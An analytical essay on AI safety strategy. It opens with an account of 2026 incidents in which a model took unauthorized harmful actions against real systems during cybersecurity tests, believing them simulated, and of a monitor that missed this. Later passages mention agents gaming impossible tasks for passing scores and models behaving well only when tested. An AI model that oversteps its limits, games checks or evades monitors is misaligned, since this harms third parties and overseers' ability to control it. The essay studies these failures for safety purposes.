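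Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, called this mistake the root cause of all four incidents. In July, Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), similarly described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This view was partly right, since Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment.

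The instructions were also incomplete, because none of the prompts stated which systems were off limits. Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions. Without a reminder of the limits, the model never stopped. It stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule stated once at the beginning might have had much less effect than a reminder immediately before the action.

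The model's judgment was a separate problem. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly stated this in its written reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions. At one point in the replays, stronger hints led the model to write that the target might be real in about 88 percent of cases, up from 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the original plan only after an explicit statement that the system was real.

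In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the exact rates depend heavily on how it built the simulation.

Oversight also failed. Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of such tests afterward instead of watching them live. In July, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs, and it found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August. The July search turned up six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. A failure this rare would probably never appear in a few hundred tests, but a company testing on Anthropic's scale should expect it.

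One of Anthropic's newer monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it couldn't. The model had reasoned that the environment was only a simulation, and reading this led the monitor to the same conclusion. In terms of the Swiss cheese model, a single flaw made holes in two layers of defense, the model and its monitor.

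Some of the conditions behind the incidents were organizational. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense. In the spring it was also producing training environments, the simulated tasks that models practice on, faster than it could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about these environments as false alarms. A company-wide security effort had overlooked tests run by outside partners.

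Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits and accept failure. The company released the other, which employees found much more usable, and is now reasonably confident that leaving those tasks out was a mistake. Several factors from the 2022 list appear here, including pressure to deliver, thin defenses and weak inspection. Reviewers may have dismissed the warnings because of alarm fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't give their reason.

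The shares of blame again add up to more than 100 percent. According to Anthropic, a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. A well-timed reminder would have stopped most of the replayed harmful actions, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably detect this kind of behavior. Each measure might have been nearly enough by itself, so calling one missing measure "the cause" is arbitrary.

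Treating the open connection as the root cause would not explain what Mythos 5 did elsewhere. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the same model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake was not to blame. Leveson said something similar about Bhopal, that fixing the trigger of one accident left the conditions for another in place.

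Anthropic looked for a root cause of biased reasoning in Mythos 5 but didn't find a definitive one. Researchers then compared the released model with another version, which they trained from the same partly trained model on a wider range of tasks about respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence for working on contributing factors, because the researchers reduced the behavior without fully understanding where it came from.

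They could also replay the accident with one condition changed, which investigators at Bhopal could not do. But this works only for the model and its immediate surroundings. Nobody can rerun the events of that spring at Anthropic with a slower release schedule or more reviewers. Most of the evidence also comes from the company under investigation, which relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent inquiry.

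### What carries over from other industries

Nobody could replay a catastrophe that ended humanity, so Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 argument relies on contributing factors borrowed from older industries. They wrote that the concepts of safety engineering had stood the test of time across dozens of industries and had allowed people to run dangerous systems "without catastrophes". The disasters at Bhopal and Fukushima make that hard to accept as a general description.

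Industries that became safer often learned from repeated accidents. Leveson recounts how high-pressure steam engines caused frequent explosions in the nineteenth century. The safety devices engineers added didn't work because nobody understood well enough what happened inside a boiler. Accident rates fell quickly only after the middle of the century, when the science had caught up. By 2004 Leveson already thought that technology was changing too fast for this kind of learning, and she wanted more effort to go into preventing the first accident.

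Organizations that must avoid even a first accident helped inspire the research on high reliability. *Organizing for Reliability* quotes a recollection of the early interest in groups for which "the first error was the last trial". Some of these groups had almost no serious errors, but they mostly worked with mature technology and could learn from near misses. Anyone who cites them in support of AI safety has to explain how an AI company could understand its systems as well as these groups understood theirs.

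Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, suggests that a system for learning from smaller incidents could prevent some disasters. Many disasters happened because organizations had ignored such incidents. Anthropic calls the incidents of 2026 "valuable warning shots", and it responded by adding live monitors, stricter rules for outside testers and new tests before release.

It does require a future catastrophe to share some causes with the incidents people notice. Mythos 5 didn't try to hide what it was doing. A more capable model might behave well whenever it recognizes a test, and Anthropic expects that this could make auditing harder. People might then see few warning incidents, or none of the kind that matters most.

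Having plenty of accidents to study isn't enough either. A paper on healthcare, also called *Safety III*, notes that hospitals have made only limited progress against preventable harm since a major American report in 1999, apart from a few targeted areas. It proposes a version of Leveson's approach and attributes the limited progress to older methods. Still, hospitals have had far more cases to learn from than AI companies, so their record is a reason not to expect quick results from safety practices in a new field.

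The case for borrowing an idea is strongest where AI researchers can test it directly. They can measure whether isolation, clear limits, live monitoring or different training tasks reduce harmful behavior, and Anthropic has begun to do so. For safety budgets, competition and culture, they mainly have accident reports from other industries and a few case studies of their own. This evidence is a good reason to take those factors seriously, but a funder can't use it to estimate how much another million dollars would improve safety.

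## The arithmetic behind "no single intervention"

Hendrycks and Woodside support the fourth step of their argument, that no single intervention secures safety, with a simple model. They wrote in their third post that the factors behind a system's safety probably multiply, and they explained the idea in their fourth. As a formula, the model is

S = x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ

where S is overall safety and each x is one factor, such as the quality of the technical safety methods or the chance that a careful company builds the first very powerful system. If the factors added up, strength in one could make up for weakness in another. When they multiply, one factor near zero pulls the whole product toward zero.

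### Long tails and weak factors

The fourth post uses the model to explain why a few researchers have most of the influence. A researcher with excellent judgment achieves nothing without time to work. If each of ten factors either doubles or halves a researcher's output, with equal probability, about 56 of 1,024 researchers will have at least eight factors in their favor, and they will produce about 68 percent of the total. If each factor instead added either 2 or 0.5 to the output, the same 56 would produce less than 8 percent.

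The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If there are many independent factors, the distribution of that sum tends toward a bell curve. Converting back from logarithms stretches the upper end of the curve, so the distribution of the product has a long upper tail.

This result doesn't carry over to safety if S is a probability, because S can't be greater than 1. The products of numbers between 0 and 1 cluster at low values instead. For example, if ten independent things must all go right and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of success is about 35 percent.

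Suppose there are four factors, with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product, S, is 0.036. Raising the last factor from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles S, while raising the third from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by only a fifth. Perfecting the last factor alone would bring S to 0.36, which is ten times higher but still far from safe, and perfecting the other three without it would bring S only to 0.1. With these numbers, no single intervention is enough. But if the first three factors were each 0.99, perfecting the last would bring S to 0.97, so the conclusion depends on the values as well as on the multiplication.

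Hendrycks and Woodside also drew a stronger conclusion, that people who work only on the most important factor are in effect setting all the others to zero. This is a mistake, because a factor that nobody works on usually keeps roughly its present value. If raising any factor by 0.1 takes the same effort, the best strategy under the model is to work only on the weakest factor until it equals the next weakest.

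To justify working on all factors at once, Hendrycks and Woodside need another premise, that each factor gets harder to improve as people work on it. They came close to supplying one when they wrote that the costs of a neglected problem often grow more than proportionally with the time it is neglected. That is a reason not to ignore a factor for long, but it doesn't show that every factor deserves money now.

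### Links and layers

In the same passage, Hendrycks and Woodside appealed to *defense in depth*, the layering of protections that the Swiss cheese model describes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together can greatly reduce infections although none works perfectly.

Any one layer of defense can prevent the disaster, whereas the factors in the multiplicative model all have to hold. The layers' probabilities of failure multiply, so a single perfect layer would be enough.

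The table uses the same four numbers in both columns. In the first, they are the chances that four necessary links hold, and in the second, the chances that four independent layers work.

| Change | Chance of safety if all four must work | Chance of disaster if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Raise 0.1 to 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Raise 0.5 to 0.6 | 4.3% | 0.72% |
| Raise 0.8 to 0.9 | 4.05% | 0.45% |
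| Raise 0.9 to 1 | 4% | 0% |

The next improvement helps most at the weakest link in the first case and at the strongest layer in the second. Using either model therefore requires deciding whether a given factor is a link or a layer. A good safety method and a company willing to pay for it are links, since neither helps without the other. A monitor that can stop a model and a sealed test environment are closer to layers.

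Hendrycks and Mazeika use the layered kind of product when they write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. A chemical company can reduce these three factors, respectively, by using safer chemicals, building its plant far from towns and giving workers protective clothing. Read literally, the formula implies that reducing any factor to zero would remove the risk. But they call the formula notional and say that the multiplication sign only indicates interaction, so it can't prove that one measure would be enough, nor does it support the claim that no single measure would be.

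Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), are more explicit about when to spread effort. For a given danger, they define three probabilities:

- c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe.
- g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global.
- e is the probability that the global catastrophe then causes human extinction.

The probability of extinction is c · g · e, so halving any of the three halves the total. They advise funders to ask which probability they can halve the most times. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, the damage would almost certainly be global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies than on trying to stop the damage from spreading. They recommend spreading money over all the promising layers only if the budget is fairly large, because the cheap improvements in any one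 layer eventually run out. They didn't model how work on one layer affects the others.

Hendrycks and Mazeika seem to disagree that improving reliability has steeply diminishing returns. They measure reliability in "nines", where a success probability of p equals k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. They argue that each additional nine makes an existential catastrophe ten times less likely and civilization last ten times longer on average.

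This claim is about what a nine is worth, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are concerned with what an improvement costs. If every nine cost the same, a funder could buy them all in one layer and do just as well as by spreading the money. The claim also holds only if there are no other dangers. Suppose AI carries a 1 percent risk of ending civilization per year and all other dangers together carry another 1 percent, for an expected lifetime of about 50 years. One more nine against AI raises this to 91 years, but a second raises it only to 99. The returns therefore diminish steeply unless someone also works on the other dangers.

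### Layers that fail together

Three layers that each fail 10 percent of the time will fail together only 0.1 percent of the time, provided they are independent. Now suppose that a shared cause disables all three 2 percent of the time. The chance of disaster becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1 percent, which is 21 times as high. Adding a fourth independent layer, which the shared cause disables too, reduces this only to 2.01 percent. Making the shared cause half as frequent reduces it to 1.1 percent, so at this point removing a common weakness is worth far more than adding another layer.

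Nuclear engineers have measured this problem for decades. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, estimate how often one cause disables several components at American plants. For one type of pump, about 1.07 percent of failure events in a pair involve both pumps. If each pump failed on one attempt in 1,000, two independent pumps would fail together once in a million attempts. At the estimated rate of shared failures, they would fail together roughly 20 times as often. The share was about 3.5 percent for failures with environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures.

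Shared failures of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. They have become so rare that Ma and colleagues expect trouble estimating them. AI developers have no comparable record, so they mostly have to reason about which of their protections might fail together.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, attempted this for seven techniques and seven general ways of failing. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current methods. Developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI's ratings, or under the supervision of a weaker system. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail for the same five reasons:

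- Capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training causes emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behavior learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

A company that used all three techniques would therefore have much less protection than the number suggests. Dung and Mai found a more promising pair in debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and representation engineering, where researchers adjust patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In their table, these two share only the last weakness. But the table contains judgments, so nobody can calculate from it how often two techniques would fail together.

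Anthropic has already found one shared failure of this kind, in Mythos 5 and the monitor that read its reasoning.

More layers can even increase the risk. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire through three mechanisms, which Ghaffarzadegan (2008) lists in *How a System Backfires*. An additional guard may let a thief in (common-mode error), guards may leave the work to each other (social shirking), and managers who feel safer may take more risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three. An AI company could also overcompensate by releasing a more dangerous model because it has a new monitor.

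### When one measure did most of the work

People have sometimes solved a problem in a complex system largely through one measure. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They later tightened the limits and have now phased out almost 99 percent of these chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The treaty had at least six things in its favor. Scientists had identified the cause, only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and those companies could develop substitutes. Richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also detect cheating. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, they used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

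Smallpox vaccination needed support too. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the disease was still killing many people in the 1960s. The World Health Organization's intensified campaign, which began in 1967, used a simple two-pronged needle and a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat. Its teams looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. It also helped that smallpox has no animal host and that its rash is easy to recognize. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

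In both examples, the central measure acted on something present in every case of the harm. For the ozone layer, this was the ozone-depleting chemicals, and for smallpox, it was people without immunity.

Whether either case refutes the fourth step depends on what counts as one intervention. A defender of the step could count the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, payments and monitoring as separate interventions. But if every success can be split this way, the claim is impossible to refute.

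A fairer test is to add one measure to the world as it was and see what happens. Jenner's vaccine fails this test, because it saved many lives but smallpox persisted for well over a century. The treaty does better, because its members used it to create some of the support it needed, including the trade rules and the payments. If we treat each factor in the multiplicative model as a separate target, we miss the possibility that a good institution can raise several at once, as DARPA's contests did when they changed what AI researchers worked on, shared and counted as progress.

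### Not building the dangerous systems

The most serious candidate for a single intervention that would be enough is to stop building the most dangerous AI systems. In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt offered several principles, one of which was that AI researchers should consider not building certain systems at all, as biologists do with some engineered organisms.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley rely on it much more heavily in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model,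 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect immediately. This challenges the fourth step more directly than any safety technique does, because a halt would remove the component that all such catastrophes share.

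But the halt has several parts that all have to work. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chip controls and research restrictions are both necessary. If governments limited only chips, better algorithms would keep making models more capable. Research is also hard to police. About half of the new algorithmic ideas behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

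Scher therefore lists 28 possible ways to verify or support compliance, from resident inspectors to rewards for whistleblowers. Many of these are layers of defense. If each of five methods had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project, at least one would expose it 83 percent of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a small project with loyal staff and few chips might escape several methods for the same reason. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, and copies of a model are harder to detect than human researchers.

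Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

Countries also have reasons not to join an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before others caught up. Scher and colleagues also acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist.

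Dung and Mai give a more general reason for doubt. They write that "Let's only build 2010-level AI" would prevent a catastrophe but isn't a viable proposal, because developers would have to give up too much.

The need for support doesn't by itself disqualify a halt, since the Montreal Protocol needed support and was still the main reason ozone-depleting emissions fell. But the protocol's task was easier because companies could sell substitutes that did much the same job. Scher and colleagues offer continued access to existing AI, but no substitute for the more capable systems that companies and governments want.

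A halt on its own could prevent superintelligence for as long as it held, but it would not make AI safe. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, possibly for decades, and researchers would have to solve the technical problems in that time. Existing models would stay in use, and their risks would remain.

### The claim that survives

The strongest defensible version of the fourth step is conditional. If AI safety requires several things to go right, each of them is far from certain, and no available measure makes most of them more likely, then no single measure will make AI safe.

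These conditions fit technical inventions best. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes a claim of roughly this scope, that no one brilliant idea will solve the problem. Even an excellent method would have to be cheap enough for companies to use, and every company able to build a dangerous system would have to use it or something equally good. The conditions fit laws and treaties less well, because a government can sometimes change incentives, disclosure and norms together.

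The claim also allows some interventions to be much more valuable than others. One could deserve most of the next year's money because it strengthens by far the weakest layer or removes a cause that would disable several layers at once.

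## Whether research effort should be spread over many approaches

The sixth step of the 2022 argument concerns where people and money should go. Hendrycks and Woodside want the AI safety community to spread its effort over many approaches, as an investor diversifies a portfolio, instead of committing everything to the one that looks best. They worry that researchers with similar judgments will all choose the same area, even if each of them is right to specialize.

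A community also spends less effort overall by working on several problems at once if the effort needed to fix a neglected problem grows faster than the time of neglect, as Hendrycks and Woodside think it often does. Suppose a problem takes t² units of effort to fix after t years. Leaving it for four years takes 16 units, while dealing with it every year takes four in total. The saving disappears if the effort grows linearly, and regular attention takes more effort than waiting if the growth levels off. The 2022 post gives no data on which pattern is typical. It also says that studying alignment by experiment would have been of little use before deep learning, so for at least some problems waiting saved effort.

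### An objection from finance

A reader commenting on the post objected to the comparison with investors. Investors spread their money to reduce variance, which is how much results swing around their average, and accept a lower average return in exchange. The reader argued that people working on AI safety probably shouldn't care about variance, because their goal is to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. They should instead consider how much each additional person in a field reduces that probability.

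The reader expected returns to rise at first, since it is hard to do research completely alone in a field, and to fall later. Safety research was so small compared with the rest of machine learning that it might not have reached the point where returns fall. The reader also found it plausible that alignment work helps only when it is fully mature, and thought that in that case the community should put all its effort into the approach most likely to matter. The reader still leaned toward a varied portfolio, because trying several approaches teaches researchers about them, but didn't find the case obvious.

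The objection to the analogy is correct. When the only possible results are success and failure, the probability of success determines the variance, so the two can't be traded off against each other. But the advice can still hold without the analogy, as an example shows.

### A hundred researchers and two approaches

Suppose that exactly one of two approaches, A and B, can work. A is the right one with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If n people work on the right approach, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−n/40), where e is about 2.718. Forty people then have a 63 percent chance and 80 people have 86 percent, so the second forty add much less than the first. If n of 100 researchers choose A and the rest choose B, the overall chance of success is

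0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/40)) + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−(100 − n)/40)).

The table compares three ways of dividing the researchers. The middle column shows the results if they had the odds backward and A has only a 0.4 probability of being right. The last column replaces the curve with a threshold, so an approach succeeds if it is the right one and has at least 80 people, and fails otherwise.

| Researchers on A and B | Chance of success | If the odds were backward | If one approach needs 80 people |
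|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 58 and 42 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

In the first column, the best split is 58 to 42. The hundredth researcher on A adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first researcher on B adds about 1 point, even though B is less likely to work. Spreading researchers out is better here because each approach has diminishing returns, not because anyone dislikes risk.

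The split also protects the community from its own mistakes. If everyone works on A and the community has the odds backward, the chance of success falls from 0.55 to 0.37. With 58 on A and 42 on B, the same mistake lowers it by only about two percentage points. This is a good answer to the worry that researchers who agree may all be wrong together.

A very small field should still concentrate on one approach. With the same odds and the same curve, the first 17 researchers should all work on A, and the eighteenth is the first who would do more good on B. The reader's point about the size of the safety field therefore has some merit even when returns diminish from the start.

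The gain depends on the two approaches failing for different reasons. Suppose instead that A and B are either both right, with probability 0.6, or both wrong, and that the two teams succeed or fail independently when both are right. The chance of success is then 0.55 however the 100 people are divided. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that the community can diversify as long as the answers to the big open questions, such as whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly, are "not highly negatively correlated". But for approaches like A and B, spreading effort helps most when the correlation is highly negative, so that one approach is right exactly where the other is wrong.

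Researchers also differ in skill, which is another reason to spread effort over many approaches. The reader mentioned being much more productive at interpretability than at anything else, and moving such people to the community's favorite approach would waste their strongest skills.

The last column of the table supports the reader's other point. If an approach needs 80 people to have any chance of success, concentrating gives the field a 0.6 chance and spreading gives it none. Even then, 20 people could leave A without reducing its chances, and a field of 160 could staff both approaches and be sure of success. Concentration is therefore the right policy only while the field is too small to staff both.

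AI safety does not clearly fit one column. Small teams have produced partial results that are already useful, such as suppressing emergent misalignment with 200 good examples, which fits the first column better. A method for controlling systems far more capable than today's might fit the last column better, because a half-finished version could fail completely. A funder could reasonably make many small grants for the first kind of work and a few large, long-term grants for the second.

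### Prizes and the division of labor

Philosophers of science have studied this problem for decades. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a single chemist the better chance, so each chemist rationally chooses X-rays. But the structure can be found only by building models, so none of them has found it.

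Kitcher used the same curve as in the example above and found that the best number of people on the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances of being right, ln is the natural logarithm and k measures how quickly a method responds to more people. With N = 100, k = 1/40 and chances of 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives 58. It also shows how far the argument reaches. A community of 100 should keep at least one person on B even if A is ten times as likely to be right.

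He then considered a second community, whose members only want to win a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize, so a crowded method is less attractive. In the example, they would settle at about 70 on A and 30 on B, where nobody gains by switching. Ambition can therefore partly replace a planner, since the community's chance of success is 0.71, almost the best possible and far above the 0.55 that high-minded researchers reach by all choosing A.

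Kitcher also examined methods that need a critical mass of researchers. If the whole workforce is barely enough to realize one method's potential, everyone should work on the better method. If the workforce is large enough for both, the community should divide, but prize-seekers may all stay with the popular method because one person who leaves can't achieve anything alone. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. AI companies and large funders can do this too, so they can start a neglected line of work that no single researcher would find worth starting.

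Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first allocates effort efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. Discovering the structure of DNA a second time, for example, has little benefit. AI safety often doesn't fit this condition, because a second working safeguard that fails for different reasons than the first could be very valuable as a backup. The priority rule gives its inventor too little credit.

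*Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that this defense depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. If many first results are wrong, giving the second researcher little or no reward discourages the checking that would reveal the errors.

A further weakness is that prize-seekers have to know how many people are working on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, removed some of this knowledge in a computer simulation. They placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a 35-by-35 grid, where distance stood for how easily two scientists could communicate. Each scientist could see others' choices only within a certain radius and chose the project that promised the larger reward.

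When the scientists could see everyone, which took a radius of about 24 units, they divided themselves well between an easy project and a hard one. At 12 units or less, most chose the easy project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the hard one. Each scientist saw too few of the colleagues on the easy project, and so overestimated how much one more person would add to it. In a separate test, Muldoon and Weisberg let the scientists disagree about how difficult the projects were. Between 1 and 7 percent ended up on the wrong project, depending on how much they disagreed.

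This criticism matters for AI safety because companies keep much of their research secret. A researcher choosing a topic may not know that three companies already have teams working on it, or that a company has abandoned it. Publishing the number of people and projects on each topic would help researchers divide themselves among topics, even if the companies kept their results private.

### Mavericks and followers

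Kitcher's chemists choose between two known methods with one goal. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models the more common case in which scientists don't know the options in advance. Its landscape has 10,201 squares, each representing a way of studying the same topic. A square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. Most of the landscape is flat, with two hills that the scientists have to find by exploring.

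They compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" ignore everyone else, move uphill when they can and occasionally try a random direction. "Followers" look at the neighboring squares and prefer those that others have already found rewarding. "Mavericks" avoid squares that anyone has visited.

Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, but the successful runs took 6,075 rounds on average. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 of 100 runs and needed only about 80 rounds. Even 200 followers found both peaks only 12 percent of the time. They circled each other's tracks or stopped partway up a hill. A group of 400 followers explored 17 percent of the valuable squares, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the mavericks explored on their own and also helped followers get unstuck.

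These numbers make the result look more secure than it is. In 2015, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson identified errors in the study and argued that it had not shown a benefit from dividing labor. They also found that deliberately seeking novelty is not always the best strategy. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reports that the original results could be reproduced in another programming language, but that small changes in the scientists' rules can make an important difference.

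The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes several repaired versions. In one, a mixture of mavericks and followers did better than mavericks alone if being a maverick took slightly more time. But mixed groups had an advantage only on rugged landscapes with many peaks, which represent hard problems.

### When everyone hears the same bad news

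The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied another way for a community to lose its variety. In his 2010 model, scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments, one of which is slightly better. Each scientist uses the treatment that looks better so far, observes how many patients recover, shares the result with certain colleagues and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. If a few unlucky results make the better treatment look worse to everyone, the scientists all stop using it and never discover their mistake.

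Zollman found that simulated communities with fewer links between scientists were more likely to settle on the better treatment, though they took longer. Unlucky results in one group didn't reach the others soon enough to make them stop testing the better treatment. His historical example was research on stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 persuaded doctors that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and researchers concentrated on stomach acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall overturned this view in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that a bacterium causes most ulcers.

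Later work showed that the finding holds mainly when there are few scientists, each collects little evidence at a time and the treatments differ only slightly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tightly connected communities did better than loosely connected ones if scientists sometimes tested the option they liked less, or were slow to abandon their current theory. Either approach has fewer drawbacks than reducing communication, which would also slow the spread of good results.

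AI safety research has some of the features that make Zollman's problem likely. It is a small field facing a hard question, and much of the debate takes place on the same few websites. An early disappointing result could therefore discourage nearly everyone at once. Funders could respond by paying some groups to continue for a fixed period after most researchers have lost interest. Individual researchers have little reason to continue without that funding. In a related simulation, scientists left exploration to others, and the community explored too little.

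Zollman valued variety as a stage on the way to agreement. A community that never gives up its failed approaches keeps wasting effort on them, and in medicine it harms patients. The comparison with investing is therefore misleading in another way, since an investor may want to hold a mixed portfolio forever.

None of these models was fitted to a real research field, so a funder can't use them to decide what percentage of funding each approach should get. They are more useful for showing what the decision depends on. Spreading researchers over many approaches is a good idea when adding people to one approach brings diminishing returns, when the problem is hard enough for first impressions to mislead, and when the approaches would fail for different reasons.

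### The reinforcement learning example

Hendrycks and Woodside used the safety community's own history to illustrate the danger of concentrating research on one approach. Until shortly before 2022, they wrote, safety researchers had spent a very large share of their resources on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the ones that earn a numerical reward more likely. Researchers chose it because it seemed the most likely route to human-level AI. This left few people to study other kinds of deep learning, such as training on labeled examples, which the wider field was pursuing with more success. Hendrycks and Woodside called the allocation "obviously suboptimal" and thought the community's leaders could easily have avoided it.

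One reader was puzzled by the contrast, since modern reinforcement learning also uses deep networks. Someone replied that people often use "deep learning" to mean everything except reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI had begun almost entirely with reinforcement learning but had since moved heavily away from it.

In the second post of the series, Hendrycks and Woodside described reinforcement learning as unwieldy, because researchers had to tune many settings to get reasonable results. They also noted that large-scale models had not yet transformed it as they had transformed work on language and images. They therefore suspected that reinforcement learning was due for creative destruction, which could make safety methods designed for it obsolete. They considered work on deep learning the safer choice in both the short and the long term.

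Reinforcement learning soon became central again. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model it had refined with rewards based on people's ratings. In September 2024 the company introduced o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, without first being trained on examples of good reasoning. During this training, its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent.

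Reinforcement learning was still central in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them.

Half of the forecast was right, since large-scale models did transform reinforcement learning. Companies now mostly apply it to networks already trained on enormous amounts of text. The older practice of training a program from scratch in a simple game became much less important to frontier AI.

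The prediction about safety research was less accurate. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short video clips looked better and training the robot on a reward learned from their choices. This was the kind of safety research on reinforcement learning that seemed likely to disappear. Essentially the same technique later helped turn language models into usable assistants, and OpenAI had already applied it to them in January 2022, four months before the post.

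Some of the problems also survived. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but drove in circles, hitting the same targets for points. In the July 2026 incident, many of the company's agents had impossible tasks and looked for other ways to get a passing score. The systems are very different, but both pursued the score at the expense of what their designers wanted, so research on that problem in the years between would still have been useful.

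This history doesn't prove that the early concentration was wise. The researchers who concentrated on reinforcement learning mostly didn't foresee that it would become important through its use in language models, and they needed colleagues who understood those models. In the example with 100 researchers, suppose that success requires both A and B, and that each has the same curve as before. Putting everyone on A then gives no chance of success, while an even split gives a chance of 0.51. Reinforcement learning and language modeling seem to have been necessary in a similar way, since today's models depend on both kinds of training.

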